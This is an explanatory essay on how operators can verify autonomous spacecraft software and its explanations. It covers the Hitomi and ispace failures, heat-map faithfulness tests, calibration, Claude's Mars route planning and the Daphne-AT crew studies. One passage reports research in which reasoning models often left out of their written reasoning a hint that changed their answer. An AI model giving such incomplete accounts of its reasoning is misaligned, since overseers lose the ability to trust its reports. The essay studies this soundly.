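Hitomi, an X-ray observatory, broke up in Earth orbit on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs what happened.

The control software worked out the satellite's orientation using gyroscopes and a star tracker. The gyroscopes measured rotation quickly, but their small errors added up over time. The star tracker measured orientation directly from the positions of stars, and the software used those measurements to estimate the gyroscopes' error and subtract it.

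Early that morning, Japanese time, Hitomi turned towards a new target. The failure then developed as follows:

1. At about 04:10, the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscopes' error. The estimate jumped to 21.7 degrees per hour, far too high. This had happened after earlier turns, and star tracker readings had quickly corrected it.
2. This time the star tracker dropped out almost at once. It was back by about 04:14, but at 21.7 degrees per hour an estimate drifts by a full degree in less than three minutes.
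3. The software had a rule to ignore the star tracker if it differed from the estimate by more than one degree. It therefore rejected the correct readings from then on.
4. Hitomi was not rotating, but the software calculated that it was. It used the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a satellite, to stop the supposed rotation, and so made the satellite rotate.

Hitomi now turned at about 21.7 degrees per hour while its software estimated that it was holding still.

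Plenty of evidence contradicted this. The star tracker was measuring the real orientation. The solar panels had turned away from the Sun and produced less power. Some parts of the satellite were warmer than expected and others colder. The momentum stored in the reaction wheels kept rising and had reached 112 newton-meter-seconds by the last contact, against a limit of 120.

Hitomi had software to protect against pointing away from the Sun, but it calculated the Sun's direction from the same faulty estimate. The satellite also carried a sun sensor, but the designers decided not to use it for this check because its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles in normal operation, and they wanted to avoid interrupting observations unnecessarily. The orientation and the Sun's position both appeared normal, but neither confirmed the other because both depended on the same estimate.

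When the wheels reached their limit, Hitomi switched to its thrusters. Operators had sent it new thruster settings on February 28. The settings contained a data entry error, and nobody had checked them in a simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until, at about 10:37, its solar panels broke off.

Evidence of the problem reached Earth in time for someone to act on it, but JAXA had no arrangement that day for anyone to do so. Ground stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry during passes that began at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and all three sets showed the wrong orientation and odd temperatures. JAXA was using these passes only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry. A person watching the first pass would have had almost five hours to respond, but would also have needed a way to send commands. JAXA had run command operations around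 the clock in the first days after launch, but since the end of February it had sent commands only from Uchinoura in Japan, whose next contact came after the breakup.

### When is a sensor that disagrees broken?

Hitomi's rule for ignoring the star tracker was defensible. The tracker was a new design, and JAXA lists 19 other times since launch when it lost track of the stars or produced invalid data. The gyroscopes were accurate over short periods, so a single disagreement between the two probably meant that the star tracker was wrong.

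A long run of disagreements is much stronger evidence of a bad estimate than a single one. Suppose that noise spoils one star tracker reading in 100, independently each time, and that the chance of a bad estimate starts at one in 10,000. If the estimate is bad, every reading disagrees with it, so each disagreement multiplies the odds of a bad estimate by 100. The probability is about 1 percent after one disagreement, 50 percent after two and 99 percent after three. Hitomi's software treated each disagreement as if it were the first, however many had come before it.

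The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility of a permanently broken star tracker, which would also disagree every time. A run of disagreements shows that something is wrong, but the software or an operator needs a third source of information to find out what. For Hitomi, the sun sensor or the power from the solar panels would have worked. JAXA has since recommended that satellites not keep rejecting a star tracker for long periods, and that they use measurements such as these to detect a wrong orientation.

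### A lander five kilometers too high

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in much the same way. According to ispace (2023), the lander slowed to less than one meter per second and estimated its altitude as zero while still about five kilometers above the Moon.

On the way to its landing site, ispace's lander flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometers. The altitude measured by its laser rangefinder suddenly rose. SpaceNews reports that the software wasn't programmed for such a change and treated the rangefinder as broken. ispace had deliberately chosen this behavior to protect the lander against a sensor failure. From then on, the software ignored the rangefinder's correct readings.

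At one meter per second, the remaining five kilometers would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander ran out of fuel before then, fell, and hit the surface at over 100 meters per second.

A terrain map would have explained the jump in measured altitude. ispace had originally planned to land on a plain with few craters, but moved the site into the crater Atlas after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The software's rule suited the original site, where a sudden change of three kilometers would almost certainly have meant a broken rangefinder. But a working rangefinder was bound to show such a change as the lander crossed the rim of Atlas. The lander also didn't touch down when its estimated altitude reached zero, which was further evidence that the estimate was wrong.

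It is less clear than with Hitomi whether anyone could have acted. The lander stayed in contact until it crashed, and the signal delay was short enough to allow a response. But ispace doesn't say whether its operators could see the rejected readings during the descent, or had a command to make the software accept them. They would have had to find the fault while the lander was burning the fuel it needed to land. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* credits a group of radio enthusiasts with working out from the lander's telemetry, before ispace's announcement, that it had run out of fuel. They made that diagnosis after the crash, so it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it.

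Both spacecraft ran conventional control software, with no onboard planner or learned detector. Their failures show that software can reject correct evidence and keep reporting a normal state, and that operators won't find out unless the rejected evidence reaches someone. Because both are known failures, they can't show how often a similar rule has saved a spacecraft from a sensor that really was broken.

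### What to put in the message

A useful report should include a sample of the evidence, a confidence level, the health of the sensor, and the alternatives the software rejected. Most of this takes little bandwidth.

For the Europa Clipper prototype, a good sample would be the average brightness of each of the 1,024 sectors around the moon. At eight bits each and the Cassini data rate used earlier, the averages would take a tenth of a second to send, compared with a minute and a half for a full image. Operators could then try other thresholds on the ground. The averages would be meaningless if the software had fitted its circle in the wrong place, so a small copy of the image would be worth adding now and then.

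Wagstaff and colleagues consider sending only the part of an image that contains a plume, which helps operators check positive reports. To check negative reports, operators need a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing. With the invented numbers, a sample of ten would include at least one missed plume 87 percent of the time if the threshold was wrong, but only 23 percent if it was right. These figures assume that the passes are independent and that a person can recognize a plume in the image.

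A confidence figure should come with the prior that went into it. Suppose the spacecraft reports that a plume is 82 percent likely, and its software assumed that plumes occur on 20 percent of passes. A scientist who thinks they occur on 1 percent of passes should put the probability at about 15 percent, but can't work that out without knowing what the software assumed. Engineers also have to test whether the stated confidence matches how often the detector is right.

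To help the operator judge sensor health, the report should include whether the software completed its search and which threshold and gain it used. Reading back the threshold takes a few bytes and could reveal a wrong setting in one pass, whereas twenty negative reports would only make a wrong setting probable.

Rejected alternatives are perhaps the easiest part of a report to leave out, because the software has already dismissed them. For the plume detector, they might be bright spots that it attributed to radiation. During the 05:49 pass, Hitomi could have reported that its star tracker disagreed with its estimated orientation and that it had been rejecting the tracker's readings for an hour and a half. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* proposes something similar for fault reports, with software adding context to the output of a neural network that detects anomalies.

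Hitomi's telemetry already included a count of how many times in a row the star tracker had failed to update the estimate. The project had discussed an automatic alarm for missing updates, but decided that operators on the ground could handle them. According to JAXA, the team did not adequately communicate the procedure for handling them, and the operators made no special response.

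## How can one check that an explanation is true to what the machine saw and computed?

The operator of the waste-store rover can use an image of the supposed obstacle to judge whether the way to B was blocked, but the image doesn't show whether the obstacle made the rover choose C. If the rover's software follows explicit rules, engineers can find out by applying the rules again. Rerunning a neural network reproduces its answer, but not a reason that a person can read. A further step has to produce the explanation, which can be wrong even when the network's answer is right.

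### Four properties that can fail separately

A report can contain a correct observation, a faithful explanation, calibrated confidence and a persuasive account, but any one of these can be missing when the other three are present. In the first three of these invented cases, the scientist reading the report believes it.

| What fails | Case |
|---|---|
| Correct observation | Bright ice sets off the plume detector. The explanation points to the ice. The stated confidence is 80 percent, and 80 percent of such reports are right, but this one is wrong. |
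| Faithful explanation | There is a plume, and 80 percent is the right confidence. The explanation points to the plume, but the detector responded to glare in a corner of the image. |
| Calibrated confidence | There is a plume, and the detector responded to it. The stated confidence is 99 percent, but only 80 percent of such reports are right. |
| Persuasive account | There is a plume, the detector responded to it, and 80 percent is the right confidence. The explanation is a table of 1,024 brightness values, and the scientist dismisses it. |

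Of the four, a reader can judge only persuasiveness from the report alone. Checking the observation requires other evidence about the moon, checking faithfulness requires experiments on the software, and checking calibration requires a record of many reports.

### Testing a heat map

A heat map colors each part of an image by how much it supposedly contributed to a network's answer. One method, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and measures how far the network's confidence falls. If covering a patch lowers the network's confidence that the image shows a plume from 0.90 to 0.30, the patch gets a score of 0.60. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes inside the network.

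To test a map, researchers can cover the pixels it marks and, separately, a random area of the same size. If the map is faithful, covering the marked pixels should lower the model's confidence much more.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) shows with satellite images of Earth that this test can mislead. When the researchers covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the network's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. When they covered most of the image, the confidence was still 0.38. Enough farmland remained for the network to recognize. Networks also respond unpredictably to images unlike those in their training, such as fields with black rectangles. Black would be a sensible replacement for a plume against a dark sky, but not for one in front of the moon's bright surface.

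Klotz and colleagues then rated ten tests of heat maps on three satellite datasets. A reliable test should give steady scores after a trivial disturbance and clearly worse ones after a severe one. Two tests that remove pixels scored only 0.56 and 0.60 for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating also depended on how a test removed pixels. In a further experiment on one dataset, a removal test scored 0.61 when it blacked out the most important pixels first, and 0.75 when it started with the least important pixels and replaced them with average values.

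The most reliable test, with a reliability of 0.79, measures whether nearly identical images produce nearly identical maps. But a method that always marked the center of the image would pass, so passing doesn't show that a map is faithful to what the machine computed.

Researchers can also alter the network instead of the image, by replacing some or all of its learned weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned about plumes, so if the heat map hardly changes, it can't have depended on that learning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found heat maps that failed this check. Others removed the marked features, retrained the network, and found that several methods had ranked the features little better than chance.

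A map can also pass a randomization test for the wrong reason. In the comparison by Klotz and colleagues, maps made of random numbers averaged 0.97 on one such test, higher than the maps from any real method. These tests give high scores to maps that change, and random numbers always change. A convincing evaluation therefore needs both kinds of test, along with a random map for comparison.

Looking at the maps can't replace these tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two mapping methods on 200 images, using a network that recognizes hand signs. One method produced compact maps that fitted the fingers closely, and the other produced broad maps that covered the whole hand. The compact maps looked neater but were less faithful. When the researchers hid everything outside the region that the compact maps marked, the network's confidence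 fell by 97.4 percent on average, because it relied on the whole hand.

A heat map explains a network's output for one image, but a spacecraft approaching a satellite photographs it from many angles. In *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025) trained an image generator to produce pictures from which a pose-estimation network would recover a satellite's correct pose (its position and orientation). The pictures consisted mainly of the satellite's edges and asymmetrical parts, such as antennas and sun sensors, and the network estimated the pose accurately from them.

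These features are therefore sufficient for the network, which is reassuring because they belong to the satellite, not the background. The experiment doesn't rule out that other things, such as glare, also affect the network's output on a real photograph. Training the generator took about half an hour on a powerful graphics processor, so engineers would probably run this check on the ground before launch.

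### Networks with readable steps

Engineers can build a network with intermediate steps that people can read. A concept bottleneck model scores named concepts, such as "fan-shaped" and "beyond the moon's edge", then computes its answer from those scores. A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples it learned in training.

The second step of a concept bottleneck is easy to test. If an engineer sets "fan-shaped" to zero and the probability of a plume doesn't change, the concept made no difference to that decision. The first step is harder to test, because the "fan-shaped" score usually comes from an ordinary neural network, which may respond to brightness instead. *Birds look like cars*, an adversarial analysis from 2025, shows this kind of problem in a prototype network, which researchers manipulated so that it classified birds by their likeness to cars.

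Some concepts in satellite images are visible only at a certain scale. *Aperture* (2026) describes a concept model that uses the known ground size of each pixel to look for a concept at a suitable resolution. Earlier models that needed no training on the target images struggled to distinguish similar classes. A readable model is attractive for a spacecraft if it is accurate enough, but engineers still have to check that its concepts match their labels.

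### Does 90 percent mean 90 percent?

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) tested the calibration of a pose network trained only on computer-generated images. The test used SPEED+, a dataset with 59,960 computer-generated images of a satellite and 9,531 photographs of a laboratory model of it.

The researchers used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. For a 90 percent set, it works as follows:

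1. The network locates 11 points on the satellite, such as corners and antenna tips, and gives a confidence *p* for each.
2. On calibration images with known poses, software multiplies each point's error by *p* and keeps the largest result as the image's score. The score is high when the network is confidently wrong.
3. The software sorts the scores and picks a threshold τ. With 999 calibration images, it is the 900th smallest score.
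4. On a new image, the software draws a circle of radius τ/*p* around each point. The set contains every pose that puts all 11 points inside their circles.

If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set will contain the true pose at least 90 percent of the time, however good or bad the network is. Images taken in space come from a different source, because engineers have reliable poses only for generated images and so must calibrate on those. The laboratory photographs show what can happen when the sources differ. The "Lightbox" ones have soft light like that reflected from Earth, and the "Sunlamp" ones have harsh direct light.

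| Stated probability | Actual, Lightbox | Actual, Sunlamp | Lightbox after correction | Sunlamp after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

At the stated level of 95 percent, the uncorrected sets contained the true pose in more than 96 percent of the photographs. An engineer who tested only that level would have concluded that the method worked.

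Some failures are easy to notice because no pose fits all 11 circles, so the set is empty. In others, the set looks plausible but leaves out the true pose. This happened with about 41 percent of the photographs in each group at the 80 percent level. A spacecraft could continue its approach on such an estimate without warning.

For the correction, Chenni and colleagues used image-translation software to make the generated calibration images look like the photographs. The software changed the lighting and texture but not the satellite's pose, so the known poses remained valid. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3 percent.

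The corrected sets are safer, but they still aren't calibrated, since a stated 70 percent now corresponds to around 90 percent. They are also less precise. In two example photographs at the 90 percent level, the typical circle's radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The translation software was also trained on the photographs the researchers used for testing. A mission would have fewer suitable images before launch, and perhaps none in the lighting it would encounter.

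Operators can't easily check calibration in flight. If a detector's true accuracy is 90 percent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 9.5 percentage points after 10 reports and 1.5 points after 400. Ten reports are therefore too few to distinguish 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent. Someone also has to find out which reports were right.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

A network can be just as confident when it is wrong, so engineers also look for signs that an input is unlike the training data. One method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Chenni and colleagues note that these uncertainty estimates come with no guarantee and become less reliable on unfamiliar data, where operators need them most.

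*GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Eddy, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict what a capsule approaching the International Space Station would observe next. The model gives a range of predictions, and a wide range indicates uncertainty. In simulated approaches, this uncertainty showed with 98 percent accuracy whether there was a docked vehicle that had not appeared in the training data.

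This is a good result for a warning that needs no examples of the unexpected vehicle. As with the plume detector, though, false alarms are a problem because the event is rare. If the model made errors on 2 percent of both kinds of approach, and one approach in a hundred involved an unfamiliar vehicle, about two alarms in three would be false. These false alarms may still be acceptable if the spacecraft can back away and try again.

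Engineers can screen commands in a similar way. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) measures how far a written command is from those used in training. Its test cases include an order to collide with the target spacecraft.

The Italian company AIKO has demonstrated a broader set of checks on a compact NVIDIA computer. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the checks caught every fault injected into a simulated satellite approach, including sensor noise and delayed images. It doesn't give the number of trials or the false alarm rate, so an operator can't tell how far to trust an alarm or the absence of one.

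Such a warning also doesn't mean that the network's answer is wrong, since strange lighting on a familiar satellite may trigger it. An image that looks familiar enough to raise no warning may still lead the network to a wrong answer.

### What internal activations add

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* describes software that translates a network's activations into labels for operators. The network monitors 16 telemetry channels from four reaction wheels on a European Earth observation satellite. It has learned to reconstruct normal telemetry, and a poor reconstruction raises an alarm.

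After an alarm, the software compresses the activations of one layer into 50 numbers and compares them with 50 clusters built from earlier examples. Each cluster is associated with certain kinds of fault, such as a sudden step or a constant offset, or with a particular wheel. The software might then report that the fault is probably a step.

The researchers tested this mostly on artificial faults added to real telemetry. The network distinguished these from normal telemetry almost perfectly, so its alarms alone would not have raised concern. The activations revealed a strong bias towards the first wheel. For offsets, steps and one other type of fault, the labels tended to indicate that wheel even when the fault was in another. An operator who followed the label could switch off a healthy wheel and keep the faulty one.

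The researchers attribute the bias to the network, though the clustering could also contribute. More generally, information in the activations may play no part in the network's answer. To show that it does, engineers would have to change the activations and see whether the alarm changed too.

The method could probably run on flight hardware. The compression produces 50 numbers from a layer that normally produces 256, so it takes about a fifth as much computation as the layer. The comparison with the clusters takes roughly 125,000 multiplications, and the software needs to do it only after an alarm. Even a slow processor like Perseverance's should manage that in well under a second. The researchers also expect the added computation to be small, but they report no timing on a flight computer.

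Large language models are much harder to accommodate. Reading some of their activations may take little computation, but the spacecraft first has to run the model, which can have thousands of times as many parameters as the reaction-wheel network. If the spacecraft or its testbed uses a model through a company's online service, its engineers usually can't access the activations.

### When a language model gives its reasons

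A language model can give a fluent explanation of its earlier answer, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced the answer.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reasoning includes what changed the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 percent of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

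The design is convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. The experiment shows that a model leaving a reason out of its written reasoning is weak evidence that the reason played no part. It doesn't show that most written reasoning is irrelevant to the answer, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down. It may need written steps to solve a long calculation, and in that case the steps are more likely to matter.

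*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can report their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the text, the model could name it only by drawing on its internal state. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials under the most favorable settings.

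A rate of 20 percent is far above what guessing among all possible concepts would achieve, so the ability is real, but an operator couldn't depend on it. Both experiments used models from 2025. Current models may have much higher or lower rates, so a mission would have to measure them for the model it planned to use.

Language models already help with spacecraft telemetry in experiments. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe SpaceHMchat, an assistant for people who look after satellite power systems, in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System*. They treat the assistant's written reasoning as a source of transparency, but whether that is justified depends on the task.

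The assistant follows a decision tree written by experts to recognize what a power system is doing. One step checks whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, which indicates that the satellite is in sunlight. Ordinary software can recompute that step from the telemetry, so an operator doesn't have to trust the assistant's account. Di and colleagues report that the assistant's conclusions on this task were 100 percent accurate.

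The assistant locates faults using patterns it learned from past cases, with a precision of over 90 percent, and gives a reason for its diagnosis. There is no decision tree to compare the reason with, so an engineer could change the reading that the assistant cites and run the case again. If the assistant cites a current spike but gives the same diagnosis after the engineer removes the spike, its stated reason is doubtful.

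### AI Space Cortex

*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a language model choose where a lander digs. The system is a prototype for missions to icy moons, and the team tested it with a robotic arm at JPL. A vision program divides a camera image into separate objects. Filters then discard those the arm can't reach or scoop, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranks the remaining sites.

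The system's "Explanation Engine" is the screen through which operators follow all this. It displays

- the candidate sites on the camera image, in green, orange or red according to their estimated chance of a successful scoop;
- a short reason for each choice, with a confidence score out of ten;
- the current step of the task, detected faults and live telemetry;
- controls for choosing another site, accepting more risk or stopping the arm.

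In one of the paper's examples, the reason for choosing a site is that it looks wavy, which suggests a soft deposit, and its material looks fine-grained, "like quartz". GPT-4o gives reasons along with its rankings, and the screen can also send it a separate request to justify a selection. The answer to that request is new text, written after the system has made its decision.

Touma and colleagues say that these justifications make the decisions traceable, but they report no test of whether the justifications are faithful. They also don't report how often sites with a score of 8 turned out to be good, so the scores may not be calibrated. They say that repeated trials gave consistent and accurate choices, but that variation in the model's output makes statistics difficult.

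Before digging, the system checks the sites themselves by using its arm to press a cone-shaped probe into the ground. In the trial that Touma and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-4o evaluated seven sites and gave its top choice a score of 8. The probe sank less than 2 millimeters at six of the sites and 67 millimeters at the other, so the system dug there and collected a sample. Probing took 230 of the mission's 520 seconds, compared with less than 18 for analyzing the image, but it was worthwhile because it would have kept the arm from digging in hard ground even if every written reason had been wrong.

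The probe can check only part of a typical justification. It measures whether the ground is soft, but not whether the ground contains "possible hydrated minerals", a reason given in another of the paper's examples. Touma and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o doesn't identify minerals and only infers what is likely from its training. A scientist would need a spectrometer reading to support the claim about minerals.

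Faithfulness would not be hard to test on such a testbed. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a suitable method for models that answer questions about images. Researchers remove the region that supposedly led to the answer, ask the question again, and compare the result with that of removing a random region of the same size. Researchers at JPL could smooth out the wavy texture and see whether the site lost its high rank.

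The operators' own instructions are also worth testing. Operators can tell the system to be cautious, curious or adventurous, and this instruction may work like the professor's hint. If a site ranks first only in adventurous mode, but the stated reason mentions only geology, the explanation leaves out the instruction that changed the ranking.

### Two drives on Mars

NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters on December 10 along routes planned by Claude, a language model. Claude analyzed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set waypoints for the rover to follow.

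According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built each route from ten-meter segments, then criticized and revised its own work. This may well have improved the routes, but it wasn't an independent check. If Claude had mistaken a sand ripple for rock, it could have repeated the mistake in the review.

Afterwards, JPL checked the drive commands independently by running them through its simulated copy of the rover and verifying more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software, and it predicted where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet. These checks did not depend on knowing why Claude had chosen a waypoint. But a simulation can reveal only hazards included in its terrain model.

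JPL's rover drivers also reviewed the routes, using images from the rover's own cameras that Claude didn't have. These gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and they adjusted the route there. Anthropic describes this as one of a few minor changes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation from Claude could not have revealed that the route was less precise than the drivers wanted, because the pictures it had used lacked that detail.

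As a further safeguard, Perseverance's navigation software can steer around obstacles between waypoints during a drive. Afterwards, the team could compare the planned route with the one the rover took. These checks are good reasons for confidence in the two drives. They give less reason for confidence in routes that Claude might plan in future, because a planner that failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

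### A practical order of checks

For an operator with limited time, it makes sense to start with evidence that depends least on the machine's own account:

1. **Look at the raw evidence.** This could be the part of the image with the supposed plume, or the unprocessed telemetry around an alarm. A measurement from a different sensor is better still.
2. **Check whether the software was in a position to judge.** The sensor may have been faulty, a setting may have been wrong, or the lighting may have been unlike anything in the training data.
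3. **Reach the conclusion another way.** A simulation, a simpler algorithm, a physical probe or a person with other data can all do this, provided that they don't rely on the machine's answer.
4. **Look up the track record.** The useful figure is how often reports with this level of confidence were right under similar conditions. For a pose estimate in harsh sunlight, results from soft light are a poor guide.
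5. **Change what the explanation names.** Engineers can cover the marked pixels or alter the cited reading, run the software again, and make a random change of the same size for comparison.
6. **Read the machine's own words.** They can suggest where to look, and each claim in them needs support from one of the earlier checks.

Engineers will usually do the fifth check on the ground with a copy of the software. They need the exact input the spacecraft used, because an image compressed for the downlink may give a different answer. A mission that expects disputes about its detections should therefore store some of the original inputs on board until the team decides which ones it needs.

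An operator can stop checking as soon as one check makes clear what to do. Once the drivers had seen the ripples beside the corridor, they could correct the route without finding out why Claude had drawn it there.

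## Do explanations help crews and operators do better?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who gets it, for example because it takes longer to read than the fault takes to fix. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test them on people. They measure five outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Task performance is what people get done, such as how many faults they fix and how quickly.
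- Workload is the mental effort the task takes. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which gives a score from 0 to 100.
- Situation awareness often comes from a questionnaire too, in which case the score reflects how well people think they understand what is happening.
- Stated trust is how far people say they trust the machine.
- Appropriate reliance is measurable only if the machine sometimes makes mistakes, so that people have something to overrule.

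An improvement in one outcome can hide a decline in another. Suppose an assistant diagnoses ten faults and gets eight right. Without explanations, an astronaut accepts six of the correct diagnoses, rejects the other four, and works out one of those four faults alone, for a total of seven. With persuasive explanations, the astronaut accepts all ten and gets eight right. Performance improves, workload probably falls, and the astronaut would report more trust. But the astronaut now accepts both of the wrong diagnoses, having rejected them before. If one of them leads the crew to shut down a working oxygen generator, the harm outweighs the benefit of one more correct diagnosis.

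### Twelve students in a virtual habitat

Much of the evidence from spaceflight tasks comes from one group at Texas A&M University, which built Daphne-AT, a software assistant that helps a crew deal with life-support faults. Daphne monitors telemetry, warns the crew when a value leaves its normal range, lists possible causes and displays the repair procedure. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database that links the parts of the life-support system to known faults and their repair procedures (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*).

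*Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution* (2021) reports a five-person pilot, which suggested that Daphne improved performance and reduced workload. Josan, Dutta and colleagues describe the first full experiment in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. Twelve people with technical backgrounds, about 25 years old on average, worked in a virtual model of a NASA habitat. Each person tried to fix five faults in a session with Daphne and five in a session without it.

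| Average result | Without Daphne | With Daphne | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Workload | 66.0 | 45.5 | 0.002 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.052 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Daphne had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

Participants fixed 82 percent of the faults with Daphne and 54 percent without it, and their workload was almost a third lower with it. These are large effects for such a small study. The result for situation awareness is much less clear. The journal version, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the total score didn't change significantly, although two of its parts, understanding and the demand on attention, improved. Even a clear improvement would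 be hard to interpret, because someone who has confidently misunderstood a fault may also report understanding it well.

More than 70 percent of participants considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy. This was reasonable, since Daphne almost always gave the right answer, according to Daniel Selva, who led the project. But because Daphne was so accurate, participants could do well by agreeing with everything, as in the study of contrastive explanations, so the experiment couldn't test appropriate reliance.

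### Eight crews, and no significant gain in speed

The next test took place in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days on simulated missions. Selva and colleagues describe a design in which crew members first worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne and three without. The whole crew then worked together on six more complex faults, again using Daphne for half of them.

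With one HERA mission complete, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But Texas A&M Engineering later reported that, across eight crews, Daphne did not significantly change how long people took to resolve faults. These crews included NASA engineers and pilots, whereas the laboratory participants had all been graduate students.

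Daphne may have saved time even though the difference wasn't significant. If the researchers compare whole crews, they have only eight pairs of results, and a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average saving only if it is somewhat larger than the standard deviation of the savings. If that standard deviation were five minutes, for example, the test would probably miss a real average saving of three minutes. Comparing 32 individuals instead could detect a saving less than half as large. So there could still be a modest benefit, but the researchers would probably have detected a benefit to everyone as large as the one in the laboratory.

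### The one-page chart

Selva discussed possible reasons for the difference in an August 2025 interview with the podcast network TWiT. One is that the two groups had different reference material when Daphne was switched off. People in the laboratory had a manual of about ten pages, while those in HERA had a one-page emergency chart like the ones on the International Space Station, which matches each pattern of readings to a failure and a procedure. For example, if carbon dioxide and humidity are high and oxygen is low, the crew can find that combination on the chart and start the repair.

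Daphne performs much the same lookup in its knowledge graph, so it may have little to add for a fault that is already on the chart, and querying it could even take longer. The laboratory result, that Daphne is better than a short manual, is consistent with the HERA result, which shows no clear advantage over a good chart.

The HERA crews were also more experienced than the laboratory participants, and they had 45 days to get to know Daphne and the habitat's equipment, rather than about two hours. People who already recognize a fault don't need software to diagnose it. The baseline, the participants and the amount of practice all differed between the two settings, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

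Selva suspects that assistants will help more with complex or unknown faults. This is plausible, but the version of Daphne in these tests was poorly equipped for unknown faults because it worked mainly from signatures of known ones. It also couldn't use anything the crew observed. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that could mean either a clogged filter or a bad sensor. A person could check the filter but had no way to tell Daphne the result. The team was developing a version that would ask the crew to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

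The team had also tested a spoken interface, but speech recognition was much worse in HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echo, and they dropped the interface for the first campaign. Crew members needed to talk to Daphne while their hands were busy with hardware, so without speech the assistant lost some of the speed advantage it could have had during repairs.

A lack of trust is a less convincing explanation. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average trust scores of 30.7 for the 12 laboratory participants and 26.0 for the 16 people in the first HERA campaign when they worked alone. In group sessions, the HERA average was 30.6. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and individual HERA scores has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance. Selva did notice that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant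 to use the assistant. At least one was also the mission commander and wanted to keep control, but two people are too few to generalize about pilots.

### Does the explanation add anything?

All of these tests compare having Daphne with not having it. Because Daphne also detects faults and finds procedures, any benefit could come entirely from those functions rather than from its explanations. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers have to give everyone the assistant and vary only its explanations.

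The Texas A&M group began studying this question in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022). Participants received diagnoses and recommendations in two sessions, one with explanations and one without, while the researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness.

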